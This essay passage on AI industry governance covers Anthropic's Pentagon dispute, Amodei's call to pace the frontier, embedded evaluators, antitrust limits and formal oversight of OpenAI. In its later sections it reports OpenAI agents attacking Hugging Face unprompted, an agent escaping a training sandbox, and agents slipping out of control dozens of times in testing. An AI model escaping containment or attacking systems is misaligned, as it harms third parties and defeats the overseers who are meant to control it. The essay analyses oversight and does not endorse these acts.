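One simple explanation, from the economics of unwritten promises, is that the gain from breaking this one kept rising. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to figures that thezvi quotes, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal. A pause would have interrupted a small business when the founders made the promise in 2023, but an extremely fast-growing one by February 2026.

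### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, and negotiations failed (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

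Amodei published his refusal on February 26, a day before the Pentagon's deadline. He wrote that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human control, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. He did not object to military work in general, and Claude was already in use on classified networks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to label Anthropic a security risk and also to compel it to supply Claude. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

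President Trump and Hegseth then accused the company of endangering national security. On March 3 Hegseth formally barred its products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The ban also prohibited contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The refusal risked far more than the original $200 million contract, which was about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. In March, Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the designation could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, because firms that sold to the Pentagon might drop Claude altogether. He had a reason to give a large estimate, since Anthropic was asking the court to stop the harm. But Amodei had received explicit threats before he refused, so he can't have thought he was risking only one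 contract.

Google, OpenAI and other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model from some uses, but the Pentagon could still use other companies' models for them.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

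On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had shown that Claude refused some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would fail during a real operation.

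Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic had told the customer what its model would not do, which is different from hiding a fault in it.

The majority's reasoning makes this kind of restraint riskier for suppliers. A supplier needs a court to enforce limits written into a contract, but not those built into its model. The Pentagon treated the built-in limits as a reason to remove the supplier. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

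On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's ban stands in the meantime, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

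### Why Anthropic gave way on one and not the other

The founders' conviction is the most natural explanation for the refusal. Marketing seems an unlikely motive, since Amodei accepted a serious risk to the business when other suppliers were giving way, and the company has kept its position through an expensive dispute.

Conviction is a weaker explanation when the two decisions are considered together. Anthropic gave up the pause because rivals would go ahead anyway, but rivals also went ahead with the Pentagon. If acting alone is pointless, it was pointless in both cases. The founders could answer that a company is more responsible for what its own model does than for what it fails to prevent elsewhere. They could add that a pause would lose them their place among the leading developers, and their influence over the industry's behavior, whereas losing the Pentagon as a customer would not.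 This position is coherent, but it also protects the most important part of the business.

Staff may have pushed in the same direction. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and, by its calculation, more than $6.6 million of yearly revenue per employee. On that crude measure, $200 million equals a year's work by about 30 people. If accepting the Pentagon's terms had driven away even a few leading researchers, the contract might not have been worth having. But many of the same people presumably cared about the promise to pause, and Anthropic withdrew it without a public revolt. The new scaling policy was long and technical, which made it harder to grasp than an autonomous weapon, and employees owned shares that a pause would have hurt.

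The refusal turned out to be good publicity, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store. Anthropic sells itself as the careful choice, so it had something to gain from such a fight, though Amodei could not have known that new customers would outweigh frightened defence contractors. Anthropic damaged the same reputation when it broke its promise to pause, so concern for the brand doesn't explain why it acted differently in the two cases.

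If Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, it could still sell the best model it could build to everyone else, whereas a pause would have left it selling an older model to all its customers while rivals improved theirs. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared less well with those of rivals. Revenue that quarter was about $17 billion, so a pause that reduced it by a tenth would have cost about $1.7 billion, more than eight times the value of the Pentagon contract.

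This seems to explain the difference better than staff or brand does, but the explanation is incomplete without the founders' conviction. A purely commercial company would probably have signed, as others did. Anthropic's founders were willing to lose a large customer and risk much more, but they would not accept a rule that could stop the company from keeping up with its rivals.

No public evidence shows that an early funder, a relative or a trustee changed either decision. The founders had the authority to make both, and the people closest to them appear to have agreed. A better test would be a case where the founders wanted to go ahead and a friend objected, but no such case at Anthropic has become public.

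Newer investors can more directly make a pause expensive. Amazon and Google hold shares without ordinary votes, and Amazon has accepted a 12% cap on its stake, but Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. If the founders decide to stop training a dangerous model, Anthropic will have to pay those bills while the revenue meant to cover them is falling.

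## Promises between rival chief executives

Even a chief executive who controls her own company has no vote, job or shares at rival companies. If she wants to slow down, she can only hope their leaders will do the same.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018, two months after Musk left its board, OpenAI published a Charter with an unusual promise to its rivals. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

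OpenAI kept the right to judge every one of these conditions, and no rival could demand its help. It would also struggle to judge whether a rival deserved help without knowing how careful that rival was. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

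OpenAI would also have to keep the promise when it had the most to gain by breaking it. If a rival were within two years of AGI, OpenAI would probably be close as well, and its investors would expect it to try to win. It would have little reason to protect its relationship with that rival, because the winner might not need a partner afterwards.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever acted on the promise, and it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it. OpenAI came closest to joining a rival with the November 2023 call about merging with Anthropic, but nothing suggests the directors thought the Charter required a merger.

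### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On September 12, 2026, Amodei tried a different approach, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being told to.

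His plan had three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

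Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and they could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings it disliked. Infobae points out that letting others watch a company is not the same as slowing it down. But no rival can rely on a promise to slow down unless someone can check it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development.

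Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Hassabis also voiced approval, but he had handed over the running of DeepMind five weeks earlier.

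Musk's agreement with Amodei commits xAI to nothing, so nobody can catch him breaking his word. Altman's support for pacing is almost as hard to check. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he explained two days later that pacing meant accepting slower progress than OpenAI could otherwise make, without stopping. An outsider would have to know how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone to tell whether he had kept to that. His promise to give evaluators an employee's access is easier to check, because the evaluators can say whether they have it.

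Amodei thinks companies copy one another's good practices mainly because they compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies usually become more interested in the practice. This kind of influence doesn't require the chief executives to like or trust each other. However, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

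No public evidence connects any of the September replies to a friendship or a grudge. Musk and Altman both endorsed Amodei's call, even though Musk had lost his lawsuit against Altman four months earlier. Hostility evidently did not prevent them from agreeing in public, though doing so required very little of them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a commitment to independent assessments. The accord is voluntary, and no court will enforce it. But it brought in four companies whose leaders had not promised to admit evaluators. A company that ignores it might also annoy the U.S. government, which is a large customer.

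The accord also gave OpenAI a less demanding promise to keep than Altman's pledge of September 12. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it said the programme supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

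### What the evaluators can see

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined cuts, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing the removed material.

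Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people working inside the company for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI selects the staff the team can speak to and can withhold information for reasons including security and intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches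 them. A safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI has kept Altman's promise only in part, because an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking permission. The company told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors may ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen access over time. OpenAI also let Apollo Research say publicly what Apollo could not see, so readers can judge how far to trust the findings. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to disclose such limits essential.

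METR will also work at OpenAI, but with a narrower scope than it proposed in October. Each company chose its own evaluators.

Much less is known about the other four signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. News coverage of the two programmes mentions no embedded evaluators at these companies, though they may have made private arrangements. Google seems to have sped up. Kavukcuoglu attributed Gemini's recent gains and faster releases partly to recursive self-improvement, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

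### Pauses after incidents and pauses on principle

OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after their leaders called for pacing, as the Washington Post noted in a report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. But both companies held some work back.

In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also halted a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

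These interruptions were expensive, but OpenAI had reasons for them unrelated to Amodei. Its agents had just broken into someone else's computers, so it had to worry about lawsuits, customers and regulators. Altman's promise may have made the September pause easier to defend inside OpenAI, but the escape is enough to explain the pause.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

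Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it. But Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

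The delay is the best evidence that a leader's public promises can slow an AI developer under commercial pressure, because Amodei would have looked foolish calling for pacing and then changing nothing. It is not evidence that one chief executive can restrain another. Amodei controlled the decision, no rival is known to have asked for it, and OpenAI did not announce a matching delay.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the dangerous part of the race will take six more generations of models. The waits would then add up to 84 days under Anthropic's rule and 360 to 540 days under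 the proposed law.

### Why one distrusted rival can be enough

Suppose that the chief executive of the hypothetical laboratory and five rivals agree to wait until June before releasing their new models. If all six wait, each company gains $300 million because better testing prevents an expensive accident. If she waits and even one rival releases early, her company loses $200 million in sales. If she releases early, her company neither gains nor loses money. Waiting is worthwhile for her only if the chance that all five rivals keep their word is above 40%.

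If she thinks each rival is 90% likely to wait, the chance that all five will is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so she waits. Now suppose she trusts four of them as before but thinks the fifth is only 50% likely to wait. The chance falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or 33%, and she releases her model. The four trusted rivals can do the same sum, so they go ahead too. The fifth company may have meant to wait all along. (Anthropic reasoned in much the same way when it dropped its promise to pause.)

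This is too pessimistic if the distrusted company is so far behind the others that its release would do them little harm. But several developers are now close together, and their leaders have reasons to be wary of one another. Musk helped to found OpenAI within months of hosting DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game them too.

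Good evaluators could help by letting chief executives trust an inspector instead of a rival. If METR had the same access at all six companies and reported that all were waiting, the chief executive's estimate of the chance that the fifth rival was waiting might rise from 50% to 90%, and she would wait again. For now, METR sees much more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so its reports can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic better than they can reassure Anthropic about OpenAI.

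The companies would also need to agree on what they were limiting. On November 30 OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI could become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. It suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Perplexity is much easier to check than a promise to be careful. But Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

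### Whether competition law allows rivals to slow down together

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Altman and Amodei agreed on the phone that neither would release a new model before June, their customers would be left with older models, and a court might treat the two companies as a cartel. Good intentions would not necessarily protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe work.

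Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. Infobae reports that he wants an antitrust waiver to let competitors discuss limits on the pace of progress. Altman replied in September that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving the public confidence in their work.

The two positions are compatible. A company needs no agreement to delay its own model, let evaluators in or copy a practice that a rival has announced, and nearly everything Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September is of this kind. The law becomes a serious obstacle when a company will hold back only if the others promise to do the same, which is the arrangement needed in a close race.

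Antitrust law makes friendship between rival chief executives less useful than friendship inside a company. Two colleagues can agree on a delay in a private conversation, but if two competitors do so, a prosecutor could use the conversation as evidence against them.

Legislation could solve both problems, since companies that obey a legal waiting period are not conspiring, and distrusted rivals would have to obey it too. Amodei now says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. Antitrust law exists to prevent similar exclusion, so it matters who drafts the limits and whether smaller developers have a say.

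## How formal powers have fared under the same pressure

Laws, vetoes and charters can also fail under commercial pressure, so they need the same scrutiny as friendships. It helps to ask who can use each one, what it can compel, who can remove it and whether it has yet changed a decision. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, which no outsider could legally prevent, but he was back within five days.

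### Who can sue over a public benefit

Delaware law doesn't specify how the directors of a public benefit corporation should balance its public purpose, its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people it materially affects. Suppose the directors release a model that they think has a 1% chance of helping someone carry out a serious attack, because the income will pay for better safety research. Under the business judgment rule, a court would uphold almost any such decision if the directors had explained it in writing.

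Victims of an attack could sue over the attack itself, but not over the directors' failure to balance competing interests, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that even shareholders have brought very few suits over such failures. Before Anthropic listed its shares, a shareholder needed a 2% stake, worth billions of dollars, to sue. Now $2 million of shares is enough, which is about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A charity worried about AI could now buy enough shares to sue, though the judge would still be inclined to defer to the directors.

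Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar weakness. According to the company's legal advisers, Anthropic and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but would be very unlikely to sue trustees who let the company release a dangerous and profitable model.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, but a state attorney general can go to court to protect its purpose. Under Delaware law, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represented the people OpenAI was supposed to benefit, whom her office identified as "all of humanity". She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore had a power over OpenAI's restructuring that no official has over an ordinary public benefit corporation.

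### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company had a strong commercial reason for this, since its 2024 investors could convert their $6.6 billion investment into debt if it did not become a more conventional for-profit. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control.

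According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plans after "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. Jennings had a reason to claim credit in her own press release, but the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, also acknowledges that the two offices strengthened its governance. This is the clearest case so far of a formal power changing a decision that an AI developer had a commercial reason to make.

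OpenAI still got much of what it wanted. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the change, calls it a major loss for the public. The Foundation received a stake now worth close to $200 billion in exchange for giving up the old structure.

The attorneys general attached conditions, and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes them in the most detail. The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The business needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell material assets.

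On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, a much stricter rule than the usual duty to balance it against other interests. If releasing a model in March is worth $200 million, a director deciding whether the model is safe may not count that money. But the rule is looser than it seems, because she could still argue that the money would advance the mission by paying for safety research.

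The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release or require safeguards. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the board of the business, but he can attend all the board's meetings and must receive whatever information its directors regularly receive.

Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco will settle disputes over it. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to losing its exclusive right to appoint directors. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the attorney general time to go to court. The Foundation's control depends on a special share, and its own board decides whether to give that share up.

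### What the committee has done with its veto

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when OpenAI completed the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter supplied some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back.

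Kolter's testimony is better evidence than exists for most informal checks, because he was under oath and described actual delays. But it does not show which models were late, for how long or at what cost. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee or that the delays cost it little. The committee received its authority in September 2024, so it may have requested the delays before the attorneys general wrote that authority into an agreement.

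In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company presented the decision as its own, with no public sign that the committee demanded it. The managers may have expected a veto and acted first.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test of formal powers. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of hacking skills but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7, days before the attack. Its software for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on those tests.

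OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about any of this. The power to halt a release cannot prevent a model from causing damage during testing. The committee's wider authority covers development, but the committee can use it only if somebody tells it what is happening. It had four members, according to Fortune (2025), all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the business.

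Under the California agreement, the business must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. But in September 2026 everyone on that board except Kolter was also a director of the business, so a demand for more staff would have come largely from people who also oversaw the business that would pay for them.

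The attorneys general had given the Foundation a year to find a second director who did not serve on both boards. It has appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021 and later worked on testing models for the U.S. government. He joined the safety committee and will be only a non-voting observer on the board of the business, so he appears to meet the condition. He probably understands the risks as well as anyone, but the existing directors chose him.

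### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He had opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena in early October, as described in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

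The suit makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and names both the business and the Foundation as defendants (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). Bonta is therefore suing the Foundation, whose control he worked to preserve. Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 agreement. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, he would need to know what the directors were thinking, but he can compare OpenAI's public statements about safety with what its agents did.

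The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, such as by treating each misleading statement as one. Bonta has also asked for an order to change how the company works and for any profits from the alleged misconduct, either of which could cost OpenAI far more.

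OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further by asking a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. An order granting that request would restrain OpenAI during development, when the July attack happened.

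### Four laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties for those earning more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but developers do not need the state's approval to release a model.

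New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require developers to undergo audits starting in 2028.

The European Union has the largest penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the most that California can seek for one violation of SB 53.

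None of these laws had produced a publicly known enforcement action by the start of December 2026. The duties in New York and Illinois had not yet begun. Some critics claimed that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex early in the year, but Bonta had not publicly brought a case under SB 53.

SB 53 may also have encouraged OpenAI to promise less. The company already had a Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy for deciding when a model is safe. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the new one weaker. The older policy requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and it covers models used only inside the company. The newer one has no such requirement and mostly covers models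 that OpenAI releases, although the models that attacked Hugging Face included unreleased ones.

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are easy to keep. A legislature can avoid this problem by setting a minimum standard itself, but Hassabis's objection to setting firm limits years in advance then applies.

| Formal power | Who can use it | What it can compel | Who can remove it | Known effect by December 2026 |
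| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public benefit purpose | Shareholders above a threshold | A court order, if the directors failed to balance interests | The board and shareholders, by changing the charter | None |
| State supervision of charities | Attorneys general | Protection of a charity's assets and purpose | State legislatures | OpenAI's nonprofit kept control |
| OpenAI Foundation's control of the business | The Foundation's board | Replacement of directors | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | No director removed |
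| OpenAI's safety committee | Its members | Safeguards, or a halt to a release | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays |
| California's agreement with OpenAI | California's attorney general | Compliance, through a court | Both sides together | No court case over a breach |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A public framework, incident reports, fines | California's legislature or Congress | No enforcement |
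| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Similar duties, with larger repeat fines | New York's legislature or Congress | Not yet in force |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The European Commission | Information, safeguards, fines | EU lawmakers | No fines |

### Whether companies drift towards profit anyway

*Amoral Drift* is sceptical of the powers that companies design for themselves. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why a company that acts morally might stop doing so, even if most of its shareholders care about morality.

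Suppose a company avoids pollution although polluting would pay better. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $60 for shares worth $50. One shareholder has 100 shares and would pay $10,000 to prevent the pollution. She gives up $1,000 if she refuses to sell. If there is one chance in 100,000 that her shares will decide the outcome, refusing is worth only 10 cents to her, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins. Directors who expect such a bid may start polluting first to keep their jobs.

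OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted the usual remedy of taking power away from shareholders, but that left the superstakeholders unchecked. *Amoral Drift* adds that equity changes what employees want. An engineer who earns only a salary has reason to dislike a risky bet, since she could lose her job if it fails and gains little if it succeeds. Shares give her part of the gains, and at an AI company she has little reason to fear losing her job, because a rival would hire her.

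The chapter suggests that a company could give employees more shares if it avoided accidents, with an outsider such as Anthropic's trust judging the results. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. A company could also borrow cheaply on terms that turned the debt into shares if it abandoned its mission, diluting everyone else's stake. OpenAI's 2024 investors obtained nearly the opposite terms, and the chapter acknowledges that few investors would buy debt that protects the mission.

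A defender of formal powers can reply that these companies designed theirs badly. OpenAI's old board could dismiss Altman but depended on him for information, and an ordinary public benefit purpose has no outside enforcer. Both faults have known remedies. The attorneys general, who had no shares in OpenAI and could not threaten to join Microsoft, did change its plans. *Amoral Drift* partly supports this view, concluding that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the matter to private arrangements.

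The reply works less well for OpenAI after 2025. On paper the new design is fairly good, with a veto, a mission-only rule and a right to staff. Yet in September 2026 the Foundation apparently had nobody working on oversight, and the business had resumed risky tests after a warning. Somebody had to use the existing powers, and most of the people who could were also responsible for the business, so better drafting would not have fixed this. By contrast, Google's ethics review had no legal force and still seems to have stopped a bid for drone work.

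The design of a safeguard matters, but drift can affect the design too, because people who would gain from a weak safeguard often help write it or set its budget. Powers seem more likely to last when the people who hold them have no stake in the company and were not chosen by it. The evidence for this comes mostly from one company over about two years, and Kolter's delays are a reason not to treat drift as inevitable.

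### How the two kinds of check can work together

A director's personal concern is more useful when she has a right to information. Toner learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, whereas Kolter can sit in on the meetings where the business discusses a launch. He testified that requests for data delayed several models. This is a real example of a tactic Aghion and Tirole described, withholding approval until someone explains the plan.

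Personal ties can also help a formal power work. Christiano spent four years at OpenAI, and a worried researcher there might find it easier to phone him than to write to a committee of strangers. He could then officially demand the test results. A committee without staff of its own may depend heavily on such calls.

Whistleblower protections make such a call less risky. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish staff responsible for managing serious risks for reporting a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can act on it. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

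Kokotajlo expected to give up a lot of money to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. A safety researcher in California can now take a serious concern to the attorney general and keep her job and her shares. The new protection doesn't cover an engineer on a product team who happens to notice a problem, or a researcher who talks to a newspaper. It also helps people who stay more than those who threaten to leave. No one is publicly known to have used it, though a successful report might well stay secret.

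Insiders without enough power have also taken their concerns to people who had it. Murati gave Sutskever evidence for OpenAI's independent directors. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise letters urging the attorneys general to block the restructuring, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The attorneys general did not block it, but Hedley welcomed the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases as "silver linings". Jennings had opened her review before the letters were sent, so they did not prompt it.

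Hedley had a large advantage over Turner at Google because the attorneys general would lose nothing if OpenAI made less money, whereas Turner needed Dean or Hassabis to risk their own positions.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can produce information that others can use. Musk lost his case, but it put Kolter on the witness stand, and Not For Private Gain used his testimony to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promises. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 organisations cited the new evidence in a letter asking Bonta to reconsider his agreement with the company, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI six months later over the Hugging Face attack, but nothing public connects the suit to the letter.

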